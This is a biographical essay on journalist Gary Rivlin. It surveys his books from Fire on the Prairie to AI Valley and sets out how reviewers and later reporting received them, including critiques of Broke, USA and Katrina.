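# Gary Rivlin: A Journalist's Career from Chicago Politics and the Panama Papers to AI Valley

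## Career in outline and the early reporting on Chicago and Oakland

Gary Rivlin (born 1958) is an American journalist and author. He began by covering Chicago city politics in the 1980s and has since reported on youth violence in Oakland, Silicon Valley technology companies, lenders to the poor, and New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. He also reported on offshore finance as one of the Panama Papers reporters who shared a Pulitzer Prize in 2017. His latest book, *AI Valley* (2025), follows the founders and investors behind generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or other content on request.

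Rivlin is not a technical expert on AI, but much of the argument about it concerns business and politics, in particular who owns the systems and who bears the losses when they go wrong. His decades of reporting on aldermen, lenders and investors who make decisions for other people are relevant to those questions. In an interview for Michigan Public (2025), he compared AI with the car, which gave Americans freedom along with pollution and 30,000 to 40,000 deaths a year, and said that a good outcome would take deliberate effort.

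Much of his later work is about startups, young companies built to grow fast, and the venture capitalists who invest in them, mostly with other people's money. He began covering both during the dot-com boom, the late-1990s surge of investment in internet companies that began to collapse in 2000. His business reporting has twice won the Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business and financial journalism.

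### Employers and books

The outline below mostly follows *Bio*, a page on Rivlin's own website. Publishers' biographies agree with it where they overlap. Penguin Random House's *Gary Rivlin*, which dates from his time at the *Industry Standard*, lists the same early employers, and BookBrowse's *Gary Rivlin* adds a fellowship he held in 2015. But publishers tend to print what authors send them, so people who read him at the time are better sources. One is the Chicago political columnist David Fremon, whose 1992 review, *The Daley interregnum; two divergent views*, recalled Rivlin's articles in the *Chicago Reader* and the side they took.

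| Years | Work | Books |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Staff writer, *Chicago Reader* | *Fire on the Prairie* (1992) |
| Around 1990 | Politics reporter, *Contra Costa Times* and sister papers | |
| From 1991 | Staff writer, *East Bay Express* | *Drive-By* (1995) |
| Mid-1990s to 1999 | Technology writer for *Salon*, *The New Republic* and others | *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* (1999) |
| About 1999 to 2003 | Senior writer, *The Industry Standard*; then contributor, *Wired* | *The Godfather of Silicon Valley* (e-book, 2000) |
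| 2003 to 2008 | Reporter, *The New York Times* | |
| 2008 to about 2011 | Author; then a year at *Newsweek* and the *Daily Beast* | *Broke, USA* (2010) |
| About 2011 to 2017 | Author; fellow, The Nation Institute; editor and reporter on projects of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists | *Katrina: After the Flood* (2015) |
| Since 2017 | Author and ghostwriter | Three career guides (2019 to 2021), *Saving Main Street* (2022), *AI Valley* (2025) |

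Rivlin says on his home page that he has written eleven books. Seven are full-length. Three are short guides in Masters at Work, a Simon & Schuster series that introduces professions through people who have succeeded in them: *Becoming a Venture Capitalist* (2019), *Becoming an Ethical Hacker* (2019) and *Becoming a Sports Agent* (2021). An ethical hacker breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find the weak points first. In *Masters at Work*, Rivlin says he had covered venture capital and computer security for years and chose sports agents because he thought their world would be interesting. The eleventh book is *The Godfather of Silicon Valley*, which he wrote for a short-lived Random House e-book imprint.

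Other counts of Rivlin's books are in circulation, and most were once correct. Open Road Media's *Gary Rivlin* lists nine, which was right in 2021, when he had published five full-length books, the three guides and the e-book. *Saving Main Street* made ten and *AI Valley* eleven, but the biographies lagged, and the one that the bookseller Abbey's ran with *AI Valley* still gave nine. Temple University Press credited him with five books in 2012, a total that must include the e-book. Simon & Schuster also gave five some years later, but its total included *Katrina* and must have left out the e-book. None of these totals appears to include the several books that Rivlin says he has ghostwritten since 2017.

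### Chicago: *Fire on the Prairie*

At the *Reader*, a weekly, Rivlin started a regular City Hall column and for a time co-wrote another, "Hot Type". He says he mainly wrote long cover articles on the racial politics that took over the city after it elected Harold Washington, its first black mayor.

Richard J. Daley ran Chicago for 21 years, until he died at the end of 1976, through a Democratic Party machine that traded jobs and favors for votes. His successor lost the 1979 primary to Jane Byrne. In 1983 Congressman Harold Washington beat both Byrne and Daley's son in the Democratic primary, then narrowly won a general election in which many white Democrats deserted their party's candidate. A bloc of 29 aldermen led by Edward Vrdolyak and Edward Burke used its council majority to vote down his proposals, and he vetoed the measures it passed. Chicagoans called this the Council Wars. According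 to WTTW's *Council Wars*, "nothing got done". Special elections in 1986 ended the bloc's majority. Washington won a second term in 1987 and died at his desk the day before Thanksgiving that year.

In *Fire on the Prairie*, Rivlin argues that Washington's coalition mattered beyond Chicago. Black voters led it, but it also drew in white, Latino and Asian Chicagoans on issues such as affordable housing, and it governed the country's third-largest city while Ronald Reagan was president. Rivlin traces the book's title to Martin Luther King, who predicted that if the movement could "crack Chicago", black empowerment would spread like a prairie fire. He also accuses reporters of casting Washington as racially divisive and hinting that his coalition was rotten, when the open bigotry of the 1983 campaign came from elsewhere.

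The book's three parts reflect Rivlin's priorities, giving far more room to racial conflict than to administration. In the revised edition of 2012, 11 of the 21 chapters cover the 1983 election, seven cover the Council Wars, and only three cover the last two years, when Washington finally had the votes to govern.

In a 1992 interview, Rivlin explained how he meant such a book to work. The wording rests on the copy he posted on his website, which marks the source as "unknown". He said that above his desk hung a line about the nonfiction writer's duty to "state complex social issues in human terms impossible to ignore". He called himself a storyteller first, but had as little patience for fine writing without content as for heavy political tracts. He therefore picked "certain representative characters" and tried to find out what made them think as they did. He believed that readers who understood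 the person would also understand the political philosophy and follow the analysis easily. He chose Chicago on the same principle, because the fighting there was more polarized than in other cities and he thought it showed more clearly something that was happening everywhere.

The people in *Fire on the Prairie* closely fit this description. Black leaders in 1983 were split between those who wanted a broad coalition and nationalists with a "black first" agenda, and Rivlin tells the nationalist side through the activist Lu Palmer. Vrdolyak represents the opposing machine. Leanita McClain, a black writer who despaired at the bias in the election reporting, illustrates the damage done by the press coverage; Fremon raises the possibility that her despair led to her suicide. Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader and later presidential candidate, appears as a rival who claimed other people's victories.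 On the night of the primary, he tried to introduce Washington's victory speech and, when that failed, tried to raise Washington's arm along with his own.

Rivlin uses the technique in his account of Washington's funeral in *Harold Washington*, an excerpt that Chicago magazine ran for the 25th anniversary of the mayor's death. He begins with two black women past sixty who had waited outside the church since five o'clock the evening before, then describes the crowds along seventy blocks of the route, chanting Washington's first name as if at a ballpark. He turns next to the national obituaries, which had dwelt on Washington's color and on 36 days he once spent in jail, and which seem inadequate after the scenes of mourning. He also compares the at least 200,000 people who filed past Washington's coffin with the 25,000 who gathered in Memphis for Elvis Presley, though he concedes that the comparison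 may be crass.

Reviewers agreed about the book's research but disagreed about its fairness. Fremon knew Rivlin from the *Reader* as "an unabashed Washington supporter" but still found the book balanced, because it covers the mayor's temper and inattention to detail. He called it the most thorough account of Washington so far. *A Fire on the Prairie*, the unsigned notice in Kirkus Reviews, called the book flatly written, too long, and often seemingly unfair, with the harshest treatment reserved for Jackson. Both judgments can be right, since a writer may be candid about his hero's faults and still be hard on the hero's rivals.

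Publishers Weekly's reviewer enjoyed *Fire on the Prairie* but did not think the facts fully supported Rivlin's talk of "a grand experiment with national ramifications". The objection was reasonable in 1992, because Washington had governed with a working majority for less than two years and Daley's son had since won the mayor's office twice. For the 2012 edition, which he cut by a quarter, Rivlin had new evidence in Barack Obama. Washington's success had encouraged Obama, then a young community organizer in Chicago, to try electoral politics. That is a national consequence, though a different one from the spread of multiracial city coalitions that the original title had promised.

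### Oakland: *Drive-By*

Rivlin moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, covered politics briefly for the *Contra Costa Times*, and in 1991 joined the *East Bay Express*, the alternative weekly for Oakland and Berkeley. Crack cocaine had reached Oakland in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the city set homicide records two years in a row. The daily papers covered most of the killings in short crime stories. In 1992 Rivlin reported on one of them, the accidental shooting of two-year-old Jerod Anthony Jones, the city's 98th homicide victim that year. He talked to the detectives, the convicted men and the families on both sides. In *Hood Ride*, a 1996 review in a Santa Cruz weekly, Mechanic called the result perhaps the best community journalism Oakland had seen in years. Rivlin lists three California press awards for 1993.

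*Drive-By* applies the same approach at book length to an earlier case. On July 8, 1990, a group of younger boys in East Oakland, one of them carrying a pipe, attacked a teenager named John Jones III, nicknamed Junebug, and someone stole the bicycle he had borrowed. The next day Jones went looking for them in a car with his friend Aaron Estill and Tony Davis, a 17-year-old crack dealer. They found some teenagers flirting under a streetlight, and Davis opened fire with a .45 pistol, killing 13-year-old Kevin Reed and wounding two others. Reed had no part in the attack on Jones, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Drive-By* (1995), but was the bicycle thief's brother, according to the Kirkus review. The three in the car maintained that they had not set out to shoot anyone.

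Rivlin argues that the causes of a killing like this go back long before the quarrel that sets it off. He starts with the families, in some cases with the grandparents, and follows their migration to California. In the second part, he shows the boys drifting into drug dealing despite their families' efforts to prevent it. He then covers the shooting and its aftermath, and near the end he quotes what the young men said and wrote from prison. By the time Davis fires, the reader knows him as a boy whose father had left and whose mother was an addict, and Jones as a bright, frail child who had a hardworking mother and sold crack to fit in.

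Rivlin sets the families' stories against the economy of East Oakland. Canneries and engine makers left in the 1970s and 1980s, taking thousands of blue-collar jobs with them. In the Elmhurst neighborhood, nine of eleven banks closed between 1982 and 1990, while the number of check-cashing outlets, which charged up to 5 percent to cash a paycheck, quadrupled. Rivlin returned to the check-cashing business fifteen years later in *Broke, USA*. Supermarkets left too, so teenagers could not even get work bagging groceries. Rivlin also challenges the state's response to crime, reporting that California's prison population grew more than sixfold in the 16 years before 1994 while the crime rate rose and dipped much as it always had. In March 1996, about six months after the book came out, voters nonetheless approved the death penalty for murder in drive-by shootings by a wide margin.

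One shooting can support only part of Rivlin's argument about Oakland. The representative characters in his Chicago reporting were mostly politicians and movement leaders, and election returns gave some idea of whom they spoke for. Nobody had chosen Davis or Jones to represent anyone. Their story shows in detail how a boy with other prospects could end up in that car, but not how often this happens or why most teenagers on the same streets never shot anybody. For that, Rivlin has to rely on figures about banks, factories and prisons. Those figures are strong evidence that East Oakland had been abandoned, though the link between that abandonment and this particular shooting is plausible but unproven.

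Critics at the time worried more about the storytelling. The Kirkus reviewer admired the portrait of Jones and found the treatment of Davis unexpectedly sympathetic, but complained that Rivlin humanized everyone, including an arresting officer who liked to shower before answering a call. The reviewer also noted that Rivlin drew on his own interviews, other reporters' articles and studies by experts he did not name.

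The Los Angeles Times' *Checking Under the 'Hood* (1996) made a more serious criticism. Its reviewer, who wrote as an African American, had welcomed the idea of the book because news reports so rarely described the families and histories of black suspects or victims. But the reviewer objected that Rivlin never explained how he had come to these families, why they had agreed to talk, or what they might have held back from an outsider. The reviewer also felt that his journalistic distance made the book too comfortable for people who live elsewhere, like watching through a one-way mirror. Mechanic, however, credited Rivlin with exploring "his own attitudes and his relationships with those involved". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Rivlin wrote about his reactions to the families but left out how he had gained their trust. Readers who do not know on what terms the families talked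 cannot tell how far to rely on the interviews.

The praise Rivlin quotes on his website mostly leaves out these reservations. His page for *Drive By* quotes Kirkus as calling the book "Powerful", but the original reads "Underedited but powerful". His page for *Fire on the Prairie* likewise takes three or four flattering words from the sentence in which the Publishers Weekly critic doubted his thesis. Authors often trim reviews this way, but it is a reason to look up the originals.

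*Drive-By* was a *New York Times* Notable Book and a finalist for a PEN West prize. By then Rivlin had had enough of the subject, which he attributes to going to the funerals of 14-year-olds and interviewing children in juvenile detention. Meanwhile, he writes, the Bay Area was "going Internet crazy".

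## Reporting on Silicon Valley, 1995 to 2008

After finishing *Drive-By* in 1994, worn out by the funerals, Rivlin turned to Silicon Valley, a short drive from his home. He already knew something about computers. In the mid-1970s he had spent long hours in his high school's computer room trying to master BASIC, a simple programming language. He started at Northwestern University as an engineering student and wrote some Fortran, an older language, before he gave up engineering for politics and writing. On the web page for his first technology book, *The Plot To Get Bill Gates*, he says he brought to the Valley an "ingrained distrust for hype". He wrote for *Salon*, *San Francisco* magazine and the business magazine *Upside* while he looked for a story substantial enough for a book.

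### *The Plot to Get Bill Gates*

Rivlin found the story in spring 1997, when a friend asked him to sum up what was going on in Silicon Valley. The rest of the country was watching the Valley, but people there talked mostly about Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, in Redmond, Washington. Rivlin joked that it was all a plot to get Gates.

The plotters were mainly the heads of rival companies: Larry Ellison of Oracle, Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems, Ray Noorda of Novell, Philippe Kahn of Borland, and Marc Andreessen and James Barksdale of Netscape, which made an early web browser. Each wanted to outdo Gates, sometimes with the others' help, but they never formed a conspiracy in the ordinary sense. People at Microsoft called them Captain Ahab's Club, after the captain in *Moby-Dick* who destroys himself hunting a whale.

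Rivlin's main argument in *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* is that greed and envy drove Gates's rivals more than any wish to make better software, and that they should have concentrated on their own companies. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found this persuasive. Salon's review, *Stalking Gates* (1999), highlights an anecdote about the programmers at Sun who worked on Java, a language meant to run on any computer and so loosen Microsoft's hold. They waited so many months for Sun to settle on a strategy that they damaged their tendons playing arcade games.

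Such stories show that some of Microsoft's rivals were badly managed, but not that they would have won with better management. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, so the rivals' mistakes cannot fully explain their losses. Rivlin could not easily weigh the two causes in 1999 because the antitrust trial was still going on. The reviewer in *Salon* complained that he built up the trial at the start and then hurried past it at the end.

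Rivlin never got an interview with Gates. The two exchanged emails once, and Gates's replies appear only in the footnotes. Rivlin relied instead on earlier books about Microsoft, extensive press coverage and interviews with many industry veterans. Not having an interview was a serious handicap for a writer who built his books around character, and the *Salon* reviewer found it odd when he wrote as if he knew what Gates was thinking. The reviewer thought being an outsider also helped Rivlin. He had no access to protect, so he could mock business magazines that printed whatever Gates told them.

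Rivlin's reporting was strongest when he checked the financial figures. The prologue takes place at an industry conference in the fall of 1997, on the day Gates learned that the Justice Department was suing Microsoft for violating an earlier settlement. Microsoft's publicist, Pam Edstrom, later called the day "one of the worst of Bill's life". Rivlin calculated that Gates had made roughly $150 million on the stock market that day.

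Reviewers of *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* enjoyed the writing more than the structure. Jon Katz gave the book seven out of ten on the technology site Slashdot. The *Salon* reviewer, whose magazine had published Rivlin's work, called the structure "baffling" because it jumps between Gates, his competitors and the history of the Valley. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found the tone smug and thought Rivlin cared more about the insults the moguls traded than about their businesses. That reviewer also called the account disinterested, while the *Salon* reviewer said Rivlin plainly disliked Gates. Rivlin's recollection supports the *Salon* reviewer, since he recalled calling Gates a "dislikable" tyrant in the joke that gave the book its title.

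### *The Industry Standard* and the dot-com crash

Soon after the book came out in 1999, Rivlin became a senior writer at *The Industry Standard*, a San Francisco weekly that billed itself as the newsmagazine of the internet economy. The magazine had started the year before, and its fortunes followed those of the companies it covered. In 2000 it sold more advertising pages than any other magazine in America. One of its columnists wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that it ran a cover story late in 1999 on people who had suddenly become rich, and that by the following September it was reporting on entrepreneurs who had gone broke, while its website kept a running count of dot-com layoffs. The magazine went bankrupt in August 2001.

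Rivlin won his first Gerald Loeb Award in 2001, in the magazine category, for "AOL's Rough Riders". AOL was then the country's leading internet provider, and startups that wanted to reach its millions of subscribers had to make a deal with it. *AOL Roughs Them Up*, a short Techdirt blog post from November 2000, is probably about this article, since the title and date fit, though it does not mention Rivlin. According to the post, former AOL employees had revealed how they bullied smaller companies into lopsided deals, and one executive recalled being made to cry during a negotiation. People had long questioned AOL's revenue growth because the terms of its deals were so favorable.

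His next book was a short one about the crash. *The Godfather of Silicon Valley* follows Ron Conway, an angel investor, or wealthy individual who invests in companies when they are just starting. Rivlin writes on the book's web page that Conway had backed 240 internet startups in less than three years. Conway was a former salesman who knew almost nothing about technology. An assistant printed out his emails and typed his handwritten replies. But he was very good at getting to know people, and he invested for himself and for celebrities such as Shaquille O'Neal, Tiger Woods and Henry Kissinger. He raised a $150 million fund shortly before the market collapsed.

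The first chapter of Rivlin's *The Godfather of Silicon Valley* explains why so many doubtful companies found backers. Venture capital firms invested a record $14 billion in startups in 1997 and more than $100 billion in 2000, which pushed up prices. In 1995, $4 million typically bought a fifth of a young company, which investors valued at $20 million including their investment. By the end of the decade, they valued a similar company at $100 million, so $4 million bought only 4 percent. Competition for deals was so stiff that even respected venture capitalists vetted companies less carefully for fear of missing out.

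The startups spent accordingly. One ten-month-old consulting firm offered a $40,000 Mercedes to any employee who brought in a recruit. Large venture firms also lost interest in small investments, so Conway made them instead. In 1998 a partner at Kleiner Perkins, the most sought-after venture firm in the Valley, liked an idea from the entrepreneur Artie Wu but was reluctant to show it to his colleagues, partly because Wu needed too little money.

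These figures are more useful than the jokes about Conway's worst investments because they show how sensible people could finance bad companies. An investor who took time to check a startup might lose the deal to somebody who didn't. Rivlin has since compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom.

*The Godfather of Silicon Valley* came out in September 2001, not in 2000 as Rivlin's biography page says. Its first chapter includes venture investment for the whole of 2000. Penguin Random House's page for the book gives the publication date as September 25, 2001, while Rivlin says elsewhere on his site that the official date was September 11. The terrorist attacks left little interest in a light-hearted book about rich people's failed investments, and Rivlin assumed that *Newsweek* would drop the excerpt it had planned.

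A Kirkus Reviews critic called *The Godfather of Silicon Valley* a magazine article padded to book length and complained that Rivlin never showed what motivated Conway. But the critic also noted that startups in which Conway's fund held shares held stakes in the fund themselves, an arrangement with obvious conflicts of interest.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz was harsher years later. In *Ron Conway Explained*, Horowitz (2010) wrote that Rivlin had "completely failed to understand what Ron does". Horowitz sees Conway's real business as a network of important people who take one another's calls, and investing as almost an aside. He gives the example of Tellme, a startup that was about to lose its biggest potential customer. A Tellme executive who had never met Conway emailed him after 11 at night to ask for a meeting with the customer's chief executive, and Conway had arranged it by morning.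 Tellme won the contract, and Microsoft eventually bought the company for about $800 million.

Horowitz had reasons to be generous to Conway. He discloses that they had invested in each other's firms and that Conway's son worked for Horowitz. He also exaggerates, because Rivlin did notice Conway's gift for networking. But Rivlin wrote at the bottom of the market, when Conway said he would be happy just to return his investors' money, a poor time to judge what his contacts might be worth.

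After the *Standard* closed, Rivlin wrote regularly for *Wired*. His profiles included a cover story on Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, and a piece on George Gilder, a technology enthusiast who was facing the consequences of his own optimism.

### *The New York Times*

In 2003 the technology editor of *The New York Times* approached Rivlin about covering Silicon Valley. Rivlin explained why he was the wrong choice and suggested people with more daily journalism experience, but the editor persisted. Rivlin may not have started on the beat until the following spring, because his *Articles* web page places an article from May 2004 in his first weeks there.

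That article was about Salesforce, which sells online software that helps companies manage their customers. Salesforce was preparing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. American law limits what a company may say publicly at that stage, so that investors rely on the official prospectus, which lists the risks. Marc Benioff, the company's publicity-loving chief executive, nevertheless let Rivlin follow him around for a day. "It's Not Google. It's That Other Big I.P.O." came out on May 9. According to Techdirt's *That Other Big Tech IPO* (2004), Benioff tried to avoid discussing the share sale, and Rivlin described the company's success so far but was skeptical about its overall chances.

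Although Rivlin's article was skeptical, the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that Benioff might have broken the rules by taking part in it, as InformationWeek's *Salesforce.com Goes Public* reported. Salesforce halted the share sale on May 13 to let the effects of the publicity fade. In a filing quoted in eWeek's *Salesforce.com Says CEO Interview Delayed IPO*, the company complained that the article had left out many of the risks described in its prospectus. Rivlin says he delayed the offering "inadvertently". The shares went on sale the next month.

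Later that year he covered a bigger offering, Google's, and then contributed to the reporting that won him his second Loeb Award. The 2005 prize for deadline writing went to "End of an Era", a group of seven *Times* articles from December 2004 about IBM's decision to sell its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo. They range from the first report that the unit was for sale to what the deal meant for China and Taiwan. Rivlin shared the award with Andrew Ross Sorkin, Steve Lohr, David Barboza and John Markoff, though his own list of awards does not mention them.

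In February 2005, the board of the computer and printer maker Hewlett-Packard dismissed its chief executive, Carly Fiorina. Rivlin says in *Tech*, on his website, that his report on the dismissal won a breaking news award from a society of business editors and writers.

His August 2005 article on Google returned to the idea behind his Gates book. People in Silicon Valley had long wanted a company strong enough to beat Microsoft, but now that they had one, many were afraid of it. Rivlin got several of them to say so on the record. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, told him that Google had raised engineers' salaries by 25 to 50 percent across the Valley. The head of a small search company said that venture capitalists always asked why Google couldn't do what he was doing. John Battelle, who had helped create *The Industry Standard*, reproduced these quotations in Battelle Media's *The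 Times Does the Google Backlash Story* (2005), but he thought the story predictable and the backlash already past its peak. Search Engine Watch's *Google As The New Evil Microsoft* (2005) likewise traced the theme back to at least 2002. The complaint was old, but Rivlin's sources explained how Google's strength affected startups, which had to pay more for engineers and had a harder time persuading investors that they could survive.

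Hoffman also appears in Rivlin's reporting on Friendster, an early social network that opened in March 2003 and had three million registered users by the fall without spending anything on marketing. Rivlin's first article about Friendster came out when the site was already losing ground to MySpace. Doug Millison, who summarized the article for the blog Silicon Valley Watcher, dates it to January 2004, but 2005 is more likely because MySpace was only a few months old in January 2004. According to Millison, Rivlin doubted that social networks in general could become good businesses, but Facebook has since become profitable.

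His second article, in October 2006, was better. The Taipei Times (2006) carried what appears to be the same story. Google had wanted to buy Friendster, but John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Bob Kagle of Benchmark Capital, two of the best-known venture capitalists in the Valley, were among those who encouraged its founder, Jonathan Abrams, to refuse. They then decided that Abrams was not up to the job, and investors and founder pulled the company in different directions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the article the best overview yet of Friendster's failure and concluded that everyone was at fault. The investors in the Conway book had too little time to examine companies, whereas Friendster's investors helped to ruin the company despite having plenty of influence over it.

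Rivlin also says he wrote some of the earliest articles about TheFacebook, as the company first called itself. That may be true of the national press, but Harvard's student newspaper covered the company before the *Times* did. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the student newspaper published a detailed profile about a year after the site opened, when the company already had 1.5 million users, and the *Times* first mentioned co-founder Mark Zuckerberg three months later.

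Rivlin's cover story on slot machines for *The New York Times Magazine* took him inside a different kind of technology company, the manufacturer I.G.T. In a passage quoted in Portigal's *Slot machine design*, he points out that each game is over the moment it starts, because a computer chip has already settled the result. The company therefore spent $120 million a year and employed more than 800 designers, artists, writers and engineers to surround the chips with sounds, lights and famous faces. They aimed to increase "time on device", their term for how long a player stays at the machine.

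Felix Salmon, a financial blogger, objected that the magazine's cover advertised a story about how slot machines were changing American culture, while Rivlin spent 8,000 words wandering around a company. Salmon had a point about the cover. But the most important fact in the article, that the company measured its success by how long it could keep people playing, came from Rivlin's visit to the factory, and a survey of American culture might well have missed it.

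The *Times* moved Rivlin to its national desk in 2005, and he spent eight months reporting on New Orleans. He later wrote business articles, including one about Silicon Valley millionaires who felt they were struggling to get by on $3 million. He loved the paper but missed writing books and longer articles. In 2008 he accepted a buyout and began work on *Broke, USA*.

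## Poverty lending, New Orleans and the Panama Papers

### *Broke, USA*

As the United States slid into recession, Rivlin wanted to know which businesses do well when their customers have no money. *Broke, USA* (2010) covers payday lenders, pawnbrokers, check cashers and other businesses whose customers mostly live in households earning up to about $30,000 a year. He researched the book for two years and attended the check cashers' annual convention in Las Vegas in October 2008. The first chapter, which accompanies his NPR interview *Turning Poverty Into A Multibillion-Dollar Industry* (2010), opens at the convention, where dancers sang "Money (That's What I Want)" in a blizzard of fake twenty-dollar bills.

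A payday loan is a small advance on the borrower's next paycheck. The usual fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. In Democracy Now!'s *Gary Rivlin on "Broke, USA"*, Rivlin gave the example of someone who borrows $300 and two weeks later owes $345. A year has 26 two-week periods, so a 15 percent fee comes to about 390 percent a year.

The annual rate matters little to a borrower who repays on time and pays a $45 fee. But somebody desperate enough to pay that fee is unlikely to have a spare $345 two weeks later. Where state law allows it, the borrower can pay the $45 to extend the loan for two more weeks and still owe $300. Elsewhere, people borrow from a second store to repay the first. After 12 weeks the fees come to $270, almost as much as the loan. Rivlin said in PBS's *What Will Financial Reform Mean for the Poorest?* that about two million people a year owe money to payday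 lenders all year round. At the same rate of fees, somebody who owes $500 for a year pays $1,950 in fees.

The book's best-known scene takes place in Cleveland, Tennessee, at the office of Allan Jones, who pioneered the modern payday lending business. Jones divided his profits by the number of stores and their opening hours to show that each store earned him only $7.93 an hour. Rivlin asked to borrow the calculator and worked out the annual total. Okrent (2010), in his *Fortune* review *Inside the ugly world of vulture finance*, puts that total at $23.4 million from 1,300 stores and calls it robbery. Both men's arithmetic was right, but a profit of $18,000 a store does not prove that the loans are overpriced.

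Rivlin found stronger evidence in the stores' sales methods. He told Democracy Now! that he had first thought of the payday loan as a necessary evil, but was ultimately bothered by "their techniques, more than the product itself". Many chains give the first loan free. Clerks urge a customer who asks for $200 to take $500. In Marketplace's *How the working poor became big biz* (2010), he described computers that print the names of customers who have stayed away for 60 days, so that store managers can call them. One manager, Chris Browning of Mansfield, Ohio, earned $21,000 a year plus bonuses of up to $6,000, and the store's owner pressed her to make such calls. These calls seem inconsistent with lenders' claim that they are simply there for emergencies.

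He also found that banks had helped to build the industry. They closed branches in poor neighborhoods, which left customers for the check cashers, and then lent the check cashers and payday lenders money to expand. By 2006 there were 24,000 payday stores, more than the country's McDonald's and Burger King restaurants combined. That turned out to be too many, and Rivlin (2010) reported in *Fat Times for the Poverty Industry* that the profit margin of the largest chain, Advance America, fell from 23 percent in 2004 to below 10 percent in 2009. More competition had made it easier for customers to get deeper into debt, and the chain's co-founder blamed the fall on how easily one person could owe several stores at once.

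Reviewers disagreed about whether these businesses exploit anyone. Lott (2010), whose family had used such lenders in hard times, asked in *Poor Man's Bank*, "exploited compared to what?" and thought that Rivlin had barely considered the question. Lott also repeated the lenders' complaint that annual rates are misleading, because a $29-a-day rental car would cost more than $10,000 a year. The complaint is fair for people who borrow once, but for the two million who owe all year, the annual rate is close to what they actually pay, as it would be for a commuter who rented a car every day.

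Dollars & Sense's *Goin' for Broke* (2011) criticized the book from the left. Its reviewer wanted the industry shut down, but complained that the book jumps around, reaches no conclusion and treats borrowers as "bit players". The last complaint is the most serious, because borrowers could have answered Lott's question about what they would have done without the loan. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing in the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2015), dismissed several common objections to payday lending but took rollovers seriously. They found limited and mixed evidence on whether borrowers who roll loans over had been too optimistic about repaying them, and wanted more research before any sweeping reform. Rivlin told PBS that people of modest means need some way to get cash, and that he wanted much tighter regulation of payday lenders rather than a ban.

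### *Katrina: After the Flood*

*Katrina* (2015) began as an assignment for *The New York Times*, which sent Rivlin to Louisiana days after the levees around New Orleans broke in August 2005 and flooded 80 percent of the city. Most people were asking what had gone wrong, but Rivlin, according to Orissa Arend, a New Orleans writer who reviewed the book, was already thinking about how the city would rebuild. He spent eight months on the story for the *Times* and kept going back afterward. A fellowship from the Nation Institute's Investigative Fund supported the book.

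His main finding is that the recovery reproduced New Orleans's existing inequalities. Officials wrote off the Lower Ninth Ward, a poor and almost entirely black neighborhood, partly on the false premise that it was the lowest-lying part of the city, as Mayor Ray Nagin called it. Much of it is above sea level, and parts of Lakeview, a prosperous white neighborhood, are lower. The city let people back into Lakeview about a month after the flood, while soldiers kept Lower Ninth residents out for another three months. Even the admiring Kirkus review of *Katrina* repeated the claim that the worst damage was in the lowest-lying neighborhoods.

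Money for rebuilding came largely from Road Home, a federally funded state program that paid homeowners up to $150,000 to make up for what their insurance did not cover. In an article for Type Investigations (2015), as the Investigative Fund is now called, Rivlin explained the program with two hypothetical couples:

| | Lower Ninth Ward | Lakeview |
|---|---|---|
| Size of house | 1,200 square feet | 2,000 square feet |
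| Value before the storm | $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Insurance payment | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Road Home grant, according to Rivlin | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of rebuilding at $100 a square foot | $120,000 | $200,000 |

The Lower Ninth couple are $50,000 short of what they need to rebuild, because Road Home based their grant on what their house was worth before the storm, while rebuilding cost about the same per square foot all over the city.

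The Lakeview column contains a mistake. According to ProPublica, which later investigated Road Home with two Louisiana news organizations, the program based grants on the value of the house or the cost of repairs, whichever was lower. The Lakeview couple's insurance had already covered their repairs, so they would have received nothing. The rule was still unfair, because it left people short when their houses were worth less than the repairs. This happened mostly in poor neighborhoods and, in New Orleans, mostly to black owners. ProPublica and its partners analyzed nearly 92,000 grants and found that homeowners in the city's poorest areas had to pay 30 percent of their rebuilding costs themselves, compared with 20 percent in the richest. Rivlin was right about which homeowners lost out, but the typical gap was smaller than his example suggests.

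He also simplified the court case over the program. In Teichner's CBS report *New Orleans after Katrina*, he said a federal judge had concluded that Road Home discriminated against black homeowners. The judge had said so in a preliminary ruling in 2010, but an appeals court overturned it the next year, and the two sides then settled. He was more careful in his article, where he wrote only that the judge had been inclined to rule for the homeowners.

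The most memorable person in *Katrina* is Alden McDonald, the head of Liberty Bank, the city's first black-owned lender. McDonald lost his home and nearly lost the bank's records, then lived mostly in a motor home outside a branch for three years while he rebuilt the business. Like the lenders in *Broke, USA*, he lent to working-class customers, but he did so on careful terms, and few of his borrowers suffered when the housing bubble burst.

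Rivlin concludes that Katrina gave the city no fresh start and that "history was destiny", a line quoted in the literary quarterly VQR. *New Orleans Born Again* (2015), a review in the magazine America by a resident of the city, argues that Rivlin should have blamed individuals more plainly, above all President George W. Bush and Nagin, who later went to prison for corruption. It also notes that most of the book covers the first two years after the storm.

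Neither explanation fits Road Home very well. Residents warned officials about the formula in 2006, and a member of the state recovery board says federal officials refused his request to let the state use higher repair estimates. The result was not inevitable, but many well-meaning people besides the mayor contributed to it.

### *Saving Main Street*

In the spring of 2020, Rivlin began following a group of small-business owners as the Covid-19 shutdowns threatened to ruin them. Most were in northeastern Pennsylvania, including a restaurateur, a hairstylist, a pharmacist and the owner of a card shop. He also followed three brothers who make chocolate in the Bronx. In *Saving Main Street* (2022), he writes that government aid and loyal customers helped many of them survive, but he gives most of the credit to the owners' "creativity and fortitude" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2022). He also argues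 that federal policy had favored large companies long before the pandemic. His examples of this favoritism include the Paycheck Protection Program, the main emergency loan program for employers in 2020.

The book appealed to readers with different politics. The Kirkus reviewer stressed the lack of a coordinated federal plan. Hollyfield, in *Gary Rivlin's Saving Main Street*, read the book as an indictment of Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, for closing restaurants and shops arbitrarily. Both complaints may be justified, since governors had to make their own rules when the federal government did not.

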